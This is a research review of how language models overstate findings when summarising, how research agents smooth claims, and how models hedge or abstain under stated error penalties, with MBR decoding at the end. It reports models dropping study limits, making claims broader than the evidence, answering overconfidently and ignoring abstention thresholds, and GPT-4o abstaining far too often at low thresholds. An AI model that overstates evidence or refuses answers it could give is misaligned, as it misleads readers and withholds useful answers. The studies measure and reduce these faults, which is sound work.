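Asking for accuracy led to more generalized conclusions from every model here except Claude. Across the study, it nearly doubled the odds of such a conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant when told not to, but they did not test that explanation. Asking the model to work step by step made no significant difference overall. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%.

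They also compared summaries that GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek wrote of 100 medical articles with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. For example, if 40% of the experts' summaries had contained one, about 76% of the models' summaries would have.

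The study measures only whether summaries are faithful to the original, so a change from "was associated" to "is associated" counts as overgeneralization even if the finding holds well beyond the sample. One generalized conclusion also puts a whole summary in that category, so longer summaries have more chances to fail. But readers who ask for a summary usually want to know what the researchers concluded, and many of the changes, like the one about dulaglutide, remove limits that a doctor would need to know.

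Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that preference training is partly responsible, because human raters may favor confident, widely applicable answers. They couldn't check this because they tested no base models. Overgeneralizing isn't an inevitable result of post-training, since Claude also goes through extensive post-training and its summaries were not significantly more general than the abstracts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did come close to a significant difference, with 40 generalized summaries against 20 abstracts. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that models may also find unqualified scientific statements more credible than people do, and so be less likely to qualify them.

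### Research agents on current models

The models in that study are now several generations old. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, found a similar problem in recent systems on a harder task, writing long reports from many sources. They call a claim smoothed if some of the evidence supports it but it is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies.

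Their measure, SmoothScore, first extracts a report's main conclusions. For each conclusion, one agent searches the cited documents for supporting evidence, and another searches for evidence that limits or contradicts it. The pipeline then groups the evidence by topic, so that favourable and unfavourable results on speed, for example, appear together. Finally, a language model rates the conclusion from 1 (not smoothed) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). Singha Roy and colleagues treat 3 and above as materially smoothed and 4 and above as severely smoothed.

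These are the results for ResearcherBench, the largest of their four sets of questions:

| System | Not smoothed | Materially smoothed | Severely smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 37% | 27% | 2% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 37% | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19% | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 18% | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 14% | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 12% | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 2% | 93% | 35% |

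The ranking is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. A human annotator rated some of the same claims, and gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of those the judge had scored that high. Gemini cites far more documents than the two GPT systems, which gives the sceptical agent more material to find objections in, but this probably doesn't explain Gemini's score. Within each system, reports with more citations were hardly any more smoothed.

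Models often extend a result beyond the conditions of the experiment or combine findings that nobody has tested together. In one report, an agent claimed that three techniques for speeding up a network would together keep a very large model fast, but the sources had only shown that each could help separately. When asked which of two approaches is more promising, models also seem to drop qualifications to justify their choice.

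#### Reading the sources helps if the model is also told to calibrate

The Luna agent opened 19% of the pages it cited, and the Sonnet 5 agent opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on short extracts in search results, which may well leave out a study's limitations. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore had both models rewrite their reports with the full documents, with instructions to calibrate their claims, or with both.

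| Share of claims materially smoothed | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 29% | 61% |
| With calibration instructions | 26% | 44% |
| With full documents | 23% | 51% |
| With both | 12% | 25% |

The improved reports were 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as the originals and contained only about 10% fewer main conclusions. One original report, written by Sonnet or Luna, advised protecting a network's old knowledge softly and never freezing it permanently, although some sources reported success with freezing. The new version recommended protecting old knowledge and listed both methods.

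Instructions helped here, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee found that a request for accuracy backfired. The two results can't be compared directly because the models and measures differ. But "be accurate" doesn't specify which habits a model should change, and if the model already classes "the drug works" as accurate, the instruction won't lead it to narrow the claim.

### Missing limits in answers to the public

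Answers to ordinary questions also need limits on scope. For its 2026 benchmark, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff annotated answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. They scored the answers for factuality, transparency (which includes communicating uncertainty), timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

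Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. Most of the recurring faults were missing qualifications. Several models presented rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and some gave old figures or policies as current.

Adding "probably" wouldn't fix answers like these. "You probably have to pay for prescriptions" misleads a reader in Scotland, where they're free, and doesn't tell a reader in England that they may qualify for one of many exemptions. "Prescriptions are free in Scotland, but in England you have to pay unless you're exempt" is more useful to both, and the model can say it with full confidence.

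Saying less isn't a reliable form of caution either. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, found that models' answers to questions about public services were shorter but less accurate when the prompt included examples to follow.

### Whether hedges match a model's own uncertainty

When the doubt is about the fact itself, "probably" is the right kind of hedge, but only if the model uses it for answers it is unsure of. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call this faithful uncertainty. A model is faithful if it hedges the answers it would likely contradict on another attempt and plainly states the ones it would repeat.

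They argue that this is a better goal than abstaining on every doubtful answer, because models can't separate their right answers from their wrong ones well enough. In the studies they reviewed, AUROC was usually between 0.70 and 0.85. Abstaining therefore discards many right answers that a model could keep by hedging. In their simulation of a model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71, cutting errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. Even at an AUROC of 0.85, it meant discarding about 28%.

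The argument depends partly on redefining a hallucination as a confident error, so that a suitably hedged wrong answer no longer counts. A developer could then report fewer hallucinations without making the model more accurate, so error rates still matter.

#### Measuring the match

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, use a measure that dates from 2024. For each assertion in a response, confidence C is the share of the model's other sampled responses that don't contradict it, and decisiveness D is how certain the wording sounds, from 0 to 1. The score for a response is

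F = 1 − average of |D − C| over its assertions.

If a model states a birthday flatly (D = 1) but only 30% of its other samples agree with the date, F is 0.3. If it words the same answer to sound 30% certain, F is 1.

Most models are confident in many of their answers, so one that never hedged could get a high average F. The conditional mean faithful generation score (cMFG) prevents this by sorting answers into bins by confidence, averaging F within each bin, and giving every bin equal weight. If the bins cover the range from 0 to 1 evenly, a model that never hedges scores 0.5. Yona and colleagues found that existing models scored about 0.5 to 0.7, which isn't much better.

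However, a high score doesn't prove that hedges are informative. If a model worded every answer as if it had a 50% chance of being right (D = 0.5), the average gap between D and C would be 0.25 and its cMFG would be 0.75, higher than the models' scores. Yet readers couldn't use its hedges to tell which answers to trust. Researchers should also check that D rises with C.

Measuring D is difficult too, because people and models express doubt in many ways. The extraction prompt in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) lists "sounds familiar" and "is what comes to mind" as hedges, and a search for "probably" and "might" would miss both.

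#### Training models to hedge faithfully

Eikema and colleagues estimate a model's confidence from its own samples, then choose hedges that match it, using psychological research on the probabilities people associate with different phrases. They fine-tune the model on the resulting answers so that it learns to hedge this way unprompted. Yona and colleagues consider this approach promising, along with prompting a model to assess its own uncertainty.

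*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) also reports that fine-tuning helped. On NQ-Open, a set of short factual questions, the fine-tuned model's hedges gave better estimates of confidence than stated percentages did. They also beat a more computationally intensive method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary.

The training data can go out of date. If an example teaches a model to say "I'm not sure" about a fact it already knows or later learns, the hedge is false. A model might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions an obscure person, and look faithful without using its own uncertainty.

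Even a perfectly faithful model would state some falsehoods plainly. The near-certain errors that Huang and colleagues studied mostly recurred in new samples, so a faithful model would hedge many of them only slightly or not at all.

### What readers do with a hedge

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude from earlier experiments that people tend to act on a wrong answer if it sounds confident and double-check a right one if it sounds hesitant. Hedging a right answer can therefore lead to needless checking, so the value of hedging depends on which answers the model hedges.

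Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 30 of them wrong. Suppose also that readers accept 90% of plain answers and look up 90% of hedged ones, in line with Zhou and colleagues' small experiment, and that looking up a wrong answer always corrects it. If the model hedges 34 answers, it might hedge 20 of the wrong ones and 14 of the right ones, or it might choose the 34 at random.

| How the model hedges | Answers readers look up | Wrong answers they accept |
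|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 27 |
| 34 answers at random | 37 | 19 |
| 34 answers, mostly wrong ones | 37 | 11 |
| Every answer | 90 | 3 |

Well-placed hedges prevent twice as many errors as the same number of randomly placed ones (16 against 8), with the same work for readers. Hedging every answer is safest only if readers keep looking up nine answers in ten, as in the table. They would probably soon learn to ignore a hedge that appears on every answer, and would then accept nearly as many errors as if the model had never hedged.

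A hedge can also make an unjustified claim look careful. Peters and Chin-Yee found that many overgeneralized summaries contained words such as "suggests" and "may". One paper reported that, among patients having a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis, aspirin led to more blood clots within 90 days than enoxaparin. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that the study "suggests" enoxaparin is more effective at preventing clots after these operations. The summary sounds more tentative than the paper, but it drops the 90-day limit and the restriction to osteoarthritis. A reader who notices "suggests" may assume that the model has already accounted for the study's limitations.

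A claim worded with "may" is even safer for the writer, because almost no result can refute it. Several failed trials wouldn't disprove "the drug may cure depression", and a patient could still take it as a reason to try the drug. If the only evidence is the trial with 40 patients, and it measured symptoms over a few weeks, the model shouldn't mention a cure.

People also disagree about how much doubt a phrase expresses. "Possibly" might mean 20% to one reader and 50% to another. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* found large differences between individuals but trained on the average reading, which will be wrong for many of them. Stating the evidence itself, such as "one trial with 40 patients", gives readers the same fact to judge.

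## Whether models grow more cautious when told what an error costs

A user or developer can tell the model how much an error matters and let it decide whether to answer, instead of leaving readers to interpret a hedge. Under the answering rule, raising the stated penalty from 3 to 9 should make the model stop answering questions it has a 75% to 90% chance of getting right. Researchers can test this by asking the same questions under different stated penalties and counting the abstentions.

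In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) says that a model can follow a confidence threshold in its prompt only if abstaining is an available reply, it has a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and it compares that estimate with the threshold. A model can fail by treating every question as one it must answer, by being 95% sure of answers that are usually wrong, or by ignoring the threshold.

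Researchers can't observe the model's estimates directly, but they can check whether its answers are consistent with the rule. If stating a threshold doesn't change those estimates, a model that follows the rule will never answer more questions when the threshold is higher. It also won't decline a question at a threshold of 50% and then answer the same question at 90%. A model can pass both checks without following the rule, for example by declining every question.

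Scores give a further check. With a penalty of L and a threshold of t, a model's average score per question is

coverage × (1 + L) × (accuracy − t),

where accuracy is the share of right answers among the questions it answers. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions and gets 70% of those right. At L = 3 it scores 0.8 × 4 × (0.70 − 0.75) = −0.16, so it would have done better by declining everything. A negative score always means that accuracy on the answered questions fell short of the threshold.

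### Frontier models respond, but too little

Kalai and colleagues ran the test in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. After each question they stated a threshold of 0, 50%, 75% or 90%, corresponding to error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. At 75%, for example, they told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below 75%, and said that abstaining would earn 75% credit. At 0, they told it never to abstain.

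The models abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception. All four had positive scores at a penalty of 1 but scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. Being told about larger penalties for errors made them more cautious, but not enough to make answering worthwhile.

Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence, which is probably right. But a well-calibrated model that ignored the threshold could also score below zero.

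#### A consistency check that only looks good under the right scoring

Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple way to reduce errors. The model answers twice, then gives its first answer if it judges that the two agree and abstains if it judges that they don't. When the prompt forbids abstaining, the model picks the better of the two answers.

Each cell below gives the score without the check, then with it. "Closed" means the prompt didn't mention the scoring, and "open" means it did.

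| Model | Accuracy, closed | Accuracy, open | Score at L = 1, closed | Score at L = 1, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's ordinary accuracy (the first column of scores), but it also greatly lowers the error rate, which is closed accuracy minus the closed score at L = 1. GPT-5 went from about 44 wrong answers per hundred questions to 14, while losing only 7 right ones. A developer who compares models by accuracy would reject a change that removes about four errors for every right answer lost.

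With the rubric stated, the check raised scores at every penalty, including zero. At zero, the check no longer decides when to abstain, so the small gains in accuracy come only from having a second answer to choose from. The experiment shows that a model told the rubric can abstain when errors are heavily penalized without losing accuracy when they carry no penalty.

The table also shows that, at a penalty of 1, the unaided models scored 0.03 to 0.20 higher when the prompt stated the scoring rule than when it didn't. But stating the rule both informs the model that it may abstain and gives it a threshold, so this comparison can't separate the two effects.

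### Penalties of up to 100

Wang and colleagues found that models barely responded to the size of the penalty for errors. Their test, RiskEval, states the penalty and gives zero points for abstaining. They ran it on ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, with questions from GSM8K (grade-school math), GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many academic fields).

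A penalty of 100 for a wrong answer raises the confidence needed to answer to 99%, so a model should decline nearly every question on a hard exam. Most of the models still answered almost every question, and their abstention rates barely changed as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made little difference.

The models' stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either, as it should not, since the penalty for an error doesn't affect whether an answer is right. This also rules out greater confidence as the reason abstention rates stayed flat when the penalty rose.

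Wang and colleagues measured how often each model's decisions matched the answering rule, treating its stated confidence as accurate. For penalties of 10 and above on Humanity's Last Exam, the match rate ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode to 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A high match rate isn't necessarily good, because a model that claims 95% confidence and answers at a penalty of 10 has followed the rule even if it is nearly always wrong.

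### Offering an abstention option matters more than the threshold

The rubric used by Kalai and colleagues specifies when to abstain but not what form an abstention should take. Moon, an independent researcher, tested how much the omission matters by adding one line to the rubric telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain".

The main tests used 12 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three post-training stages of each of four open models (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3). Moon asked them short factual questions from the public datasets TriviaQA and PopQA, and compared the prompts on 500 of these questions. At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

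| Abstention rate | Rule only, t = 0.5 | Rule only, t = 0.9 | With "I abstain" line, t = 0.5 | With "I abstain" line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 models | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, final version | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tülu 3 8B, final version | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

An abstention rate of 93% has little room to rise, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Phi-4's rate had plenty of room and rose by less than 3 points. Without the extra line, the 12 models abstained less at the higher threshold, by 5.5 points on average. They also failed the other check on following the rule. On 1% to 40% of questions, depending on the model, they made a set of decisions that no fixed belief could justify, such as declining at a lower threshold and answering at a higher one.

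The extra line raised abstention from 4% to 54% even when the prompt contained no scoring rule. Other wording changes also had large effects. At the 75% threshold, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. Asking for a reply of a few words lowered the rate to 9%, while dropping the threshold and telling the model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know raised it to 55%. Most of the increase seems to have come from naming an acceptable way to abstain, not from restricting the format.

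The same models looked very cautious about errors, or even risk-averse, when the prompt included the extra line, and reckless when it contained only the original rubric. They hardly responded to the size of the penalty with either prompt. A researcher who tried only one prompt could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about how cautious the models are.

#### Counting abstentions is harder than it looks

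Without the extra line, models often leave a question unanswered without saying so. They may discuss its subject but never name the person it asks for. Moon's main grader, a language model, counted such replies as abstentions, and they made up 7.7% of all replies under the original rubric, compared with 12.7% for clear abstentions. For OLMo 2, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, nearly every abstention was unclear, so a search for phrases such as "I don't know" would have found almost none of them.

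This affects conclusions about whether models decline the right questions. With the main grader, the models withheld somewhat more correct answers than a policy based on their self-assessments would have. The gap varied with the model and the grader, and in some comparisons it reversed. The finding that the models barely responded to the threshold is much more secure.

#### What preference training did

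In all four open models, preference optimization increased overconfidence on multiple-choice questions, by 9 percentage points on average. It also improved all four models' scores under the stated 75% threshold, though the scores stayed below zero. OLMo 3 changed the most, with its abstention rate rising from 48% to 70% and its score from −0.79 to −0.28. Scores under a stated rule can improve even as calibration gets worse, because they also depend on how much the model knows and how readily it declines to answer.

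### Giving the model the probability

A model may ignore the threshold because it has no good estimate of the chance that its answer is correct. Moon tested this by giving the model its own answer to a question, a stated probability that the answer was correct, and the scoring rule, then asking it whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 90%.

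Moon measured how much more willing a model was to answer at the lower threshold than at the higher one when the rule called for different decisions at the two thresholds, then subtracted the same difference for cases where the rule called for the same decision. A model that applies the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 small models averaged 0.037. A model that switched gradually around the right thresholds could still score about 0.22, so gradual switching doesn't explain the result.

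The models did better when Moon removed the question and answer and posed only the abstract choice. Their average rose to 0.18, and the Tülu 3 versions scored between 0.30 and 0.51, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 when the question was included. Some of these models can apparently compare two numbers but stop doing so when they also have a question to answer. Moon notes that Wu and colleagues similarly found in 2025 that models made better choices when the decision was posed separately.

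Another possible reason for the difference is that Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own confidence in the answer about as much weight as the probability in the prompt. If a model's confidence that Paris is the capital of France is close to 100%, it may reasonably discount a prompt that puts the chance at 60%. OLMo 3 relied mostly on the stated probability and still responded weakly to the threshold, which is better evidence of a failure to apply the rule.

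Models that passed this test didn't always behave well on ordinary questions. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on the test and Phi-4 scored 0.31, though on only 20 questions each. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed their abstention rate by only about 3 points.

### Evidence that confidence does affect abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that models tend to decline the questions they are less confident about. The researchers turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. The model first had to choose one of the four, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to its choice, after correcting for overconfidence. They then asked the questions again with a fifth option for abstaining.

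GPT-4o chose the fifth option, abstaining, 56.6% of the time. Its earlier confidence predicted which questions it declined far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. When confidence was 10 percentage points higher, the chance of abstaining was about 12 points lower, and the model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. The change was gradual, so the model still answered some questions when its confidence was well below that level and declined others when it was well above.

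When GPT-4o was allowed to abstain, its right answers fell from 63.7% of the questions to 30.0%, and its errors fell from 36.3% to 13.4%. It gave up 33.7 right answers per hundred questions to avoid 22.9 wrong ones, which raises its score only if the penalty for an error is more than about 1.5 times the credit for a right answer. The prompt stated no penalty, but it did warn that it was better to be safe than sorry and that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

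#### Changing confidence inside the network

To test for a causal effect, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They took questions the model had answered correctly, computed its average activity separately for high-confidence and low-confidence answers, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. Adding this direction to the model's activity while it processed a new question should raise its confidence, and subtracting it should lower it.

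The model abstained on about 28% of questions without any push. Abstention rose to 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and fell to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Accuracy on answered questions changed much less, falling from 59.2% to 53.7% as the model went from answering a third of the questions to nearly all of them.

This is good evidence that the direction controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents the model's belief that its answer is right. The researchers chose the high-confidence and low-confidence examples by the gap between the probability of the model's best answer and the probability of the abstention option, so the direction may partly encode the choice to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues attribute about two thirds of the effect to shifts in confidence, but their measure of those shifts also includes the probability of the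 abstention option.

#### Instructed thresholds

They then told the models to abstain below a stated confidence threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its earlier confidence affected abstention about as much as the threshold. But it abstained far too often at low thresholds. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%.

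Moon reports that GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model following the rule should answer every question at that threshold.

Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as the model treating errors as worse than unnecessary abstentions. Another possible reason is that the prompt described abstaining as seeking an oracle's advice. Asking an expert who knows the answer is more attractive than saying nothing, so a model might sensibly do it even when fairly confident.

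The wording mattered at least as much for Gemma. With GPT-4o's prompt, it abstained on less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and never on more than about 34%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's results therefore show only that it can respond to a threshold when the prompt is favourable.

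### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | Questions | How the prompt presents abstaining | Effect of a higher threshold or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues | Four frontier models | Short factual | Earns partial credit | More abstention, but too little |
| Wang and colleagues | Ten models of various sizes | Math and hard exams | Scores zero, while errors lose points | Almost none |
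| Moon | Open models, 3 to 32 billion parameters | Short factual | Earns partial credit, with or without an "I abstain" line | Almost none, or slightly less abstention |
| Kumaran and colleagues | GPT-4o and three open models | Four-option factual | A fifth option, to consult an oracle | More abstention, depending on wording |

The results of Kalai and colleagues probably differ from Moon's mostly because of the models. Moon also tested the final versions of the four small models on questions from SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of the same test, with the same rubric. None abstained detectably more at a threshold of 90% than at 75%. In three of Moon's model families, larger models also responded more when given the probability.

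Size doesn't explain the flat results in RiskEval, which included large models such as DeepSeek-V3.2. An earlier DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters did respond to thresholds in the multiple-choice test. The type of question may explain the difference. A model either recalls an obscure date or doesn't, but after working through a long problem it has produced an answer and may be less likely to discard it. This would fit the finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that training for step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention.

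Another possible reason is that models have to convert a penalty of 9 into a threshold of 90%, while the rubric used by Kalai and colleagues states the threshold directly. This seems less likely to matter much, because Kalai and colleagues saw similar performance in a small trial with penalties, and in Moon's study, stating the rule as points changed abstention only from 20% to 24%.

A numbered abstention option may matter more. It makes declining as easy as answering, because each takes a single digit, and it makes clear that the model may decline. None of these studies tested the same large models on both types of question in both formats, so the relative importance of each factor is still a guess.

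The results may also be out of date for the newest assistants. None of the four studies tested a model released since summer 2026. The most recent frontier models covered are those that Kalai and colleagues tested in February. Moon's November study included only open models with up to 32 billion parameters.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model doesn't apply a threshold reliably, a developer can use a separate program to apply it. The program collects the model's answer and a measure of its confidence, then shows the answer only if the confidence meets the threshold. Raising the threshold can then never increase coverage. Whether the scores improve depends on how good the confidence measure is.

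Wang and colleagues did this using the models' own stated confidence, and it improved the scores of all ten models on Humanity's Last Exam. Gemini 3 Flash's average score for penalties of 10 and above, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.52 to −0.17, and GPT-5-nano's rose from −0.69 to almost zero.

They conclude that models have useful information about their uncertainty but fail to act on it. The results support a weaker claim. All ten scores were still negative, so declining every question would have scored higher. GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was only 51%, while the thresholds were above 90%, so much of its gain probably came from declining almost everything, which doesn't require telling right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with an average stated confidence of 85%, still scored −0.46.

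Moon corrected for overconfidence before applying the threshold. In a new chat, the model judged whether its own answer was true, and the program read the probability the model gave to "true". Moon used questions with known answers to measure how often answers at each probability level were right. The program gave an answer only if its corrected probability exceeded the threshold.

The table below shows how far each method scores above abstaining on every question, averaged over the 12 small models. A right answer scores 1 point, an abstention t and an error 0.

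| Threshold | Coverage: "I abstain" line / external threshold | Gain: "I abstain" line | Gain: external threshold | Gain: perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% / 46% | +0.025 | +0.092 | +0.237 |
| 0.75 | 9% / 17% | +0.008 | +0.012 | +0.119 |
| 0.9 | 8% / 4% | −0.005 | +0.001 | +0.047 |

The external threshold clearly helped at 50%, where it captured nearly 40% of the possible gain. At 75% it captured about a tenth, and its small advantage over the "I abstain" line could be due to chance. The advantage at 50% came mainly from answering more questions. When both methods answered the same number of questions, Moon found no clear difference in how well they chose which ones to answer.

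These figures are also somewhat favourable, because Moon made the correction using questions from the same datasets as the test. When the correction came from TriviaQA and the test questions came from PopQA, which covers many obscure subjects, the program answered 29% of questions at the 75% threshold and did worse than declining everything. The program was probably less likely to be right on the obscure questions at the same level of confidence. When the correction came from PopQA and the test questions came from TriviaQA, the program was too cautious, but it still did better than declining everything at the 50% threshold.

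A developer therefore needs questions with known answers that resemble what users will ask. In a separate test at the 75% threshold, where each error loses 3 points, OLMo 3 scored −0.89 with its uncorrected self-assessments. A correction based on 100 labelled questions raised the score to −0.04, still worse than answering nothing. Using 200 questions raised it to +0.02, and using all 2,540 raised it only to +0.04.

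## Choosing outputs by expected loss at inference time

An external threshold decides whether users see an answer the model has already chosen. A developer can also change how the system chooses that answer. Suppose a model is asked when a small-town bridge opened, and it answers 1912 in 30% of samples, 1934 in 25%, 1935 in 25% and 1936 in 20%. The most common answer is 1912, but 70% of the answers are in the mid-1930s. The best year to give depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

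### What greedy decoding and sampling leave out

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an approximate search for the most probable text, and the approximation can change the output. If the model writes a year as one token, greedy decoding prints 1912, the most probable year. If it writes one digit at a time, the third digit is a 3 with 70% probability, so greedy decoding prints 1934 or 1935. This is closer to most samples, but only because of how the model splits numbers into tokens.

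Sampling produces 1912 three times in ten. If the model's probabilities are right, the expected error is about 10 years for a sampled year and about 16 years for 1912.

Either rule can output "I don't know" only if those words are probable enough. If a developer raises the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100 and changes nothing else, the probabilities and the output stay the same. Any caution in the text has to come from training or the prompt.

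### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which Kumar and Byrne proposed for machine translation in 2002, does take the cost of mistakes into account. It chooses the output with the lowest expected loss over the model's own samples, in four steps:

1. Sample N outputs, y₁ to y_N.
2. Compare each candidate c with every sample, using a loss that measures how bad it would be to print c if that sample were the truth.
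3. Average the losses for each candidate.
4. Choose the candidate with the lowest average.

As a formula, the choice is the c that minimises

(1/N) × Σᵢ loss(c, yᵢ).

The candidates are usually the samples themselves, so 20 samples need 400 comparisons.

In the bridge example, let the loss be the number of years by which the answer is wrong. Printing 1912 has an expected loss of 0.25 × 22 + 0.25 × 23 + 0.20 × 24 = 16.05. Printing 1934 has an expected loss of 0.30 × 22 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 = 7.25, the lowest of any year. Other losses give other answers:

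| Answer | Loss of 1 unless exactly right | Years of error | Years of error, squared | Loss of 1 if more than a year out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 | **0.70** | 16.05 | 368.5 | 0.70 |
| 1934 | 0.75 | **7.25** | 146.3 | 0.50 |
| 1935 | 0.75 | 7.35 | 159.2 | **0.30** |
| 1936 | 0.80 | 7.95 | 174.1 | 0.55 |
| 1928 (in no sample) | 1.00 | 9.65 | **110.9** | 1.00 |

A pub quiz would use a loss that treats every wrong year as equally bad, while a historian dating a photograph might use one that grows with the distance from the correct year. Squared error favours 1928, a compromise to which the model assigns zero probability.

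The list of candidates can also include vaguer answers and abstention. Suppose the right year earns 1 point, "the mid-1930s" earns 0.5 if true, abstaining earns 0 and any false answer loses L points. "The mid-1930s" then has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3L, which beats 1912 at every penalty and beats abstaining until L reaches about 1.17, above which the system should abstain. If vague answers earn nothing, 1912 beats abstaining only when L is below about 0.43. That threshold comes from the ordinary answering rule, with p taken from the share of samples that agree.

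#### A loss that measures the wrong thing

*It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie et al., 2023) reviews this literature and warns that MBR decoding has the same weaknesses as the loss it uses. With BLEU, which scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with a reference, the method favours shorter sentences. With COMET, a learned measure of translation quality that is not very sensitive to names and numbers, it gets more of them wrong. People also preferred different settings from the ones that scored best on the measure.

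A loss based on shared words would be dangerous for factual questions. "The bridge opened in 1912" and "The bridge opened in 1934" share four words out of five, so they would count as nearly the same answer. Minimizing this loss could mean choosing one sample over another for its phrasing, and the expected loss could be low even when the model is only guessing the date.

### Voting among samples

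Self-consistency, a popular way to improve answers to math problems, samples several worked solutions and returns the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. Bertsch and colleagues show that this is MBR decoding with a loss of 0 when two final answers match and 1 when they don't. It often improves accuracy because solutions that reach the same answer by different reasoning are counted together. But it isn't cautious by itself, and in the bridge example it returns 1912.

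The expected loss of the vote's winning answer is 1 minus its share of the samples, here 0.70. A cautious system could abstain when this loss is too high.

This only works if wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Many of the near-certain errors that Huang and colleagues studied recurred in most new samples. If seven in ten samples name the same wrong author, the expected loss is 0.3, the same as if seven in ten named the right one, so comparing the samples cannot distinguish the two cases.

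A second source of information might change which answer wins the vote. Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues describe weighting each solution's vote by its score from a reward model. If six samples give one answer with a score of 0.2 each, and four give another with 0.9 each, the minority wins by 3.6 to 1.2. The result then depends on the reward model, which is a risk if that model gives higher scores to answers that sound sure.

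### Adding doubt about the model itself

Samples from one model reflect its learned probabilities, which may depend heavily on accidents of training. In *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) therefore average the loss over several plausible versions of the model as well as over samples. Their training method learns a range for each weight instead of a single value, and they draw four sets of weights from those ranges. The more of these four versions support an answer, the lower its expected loss.

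The system can pool every output and compare them all, or average the comparisons within each version separately. With ten outputs from each of four versions, pooling takes 1,600 comparisons and averaging within versions takes 400.

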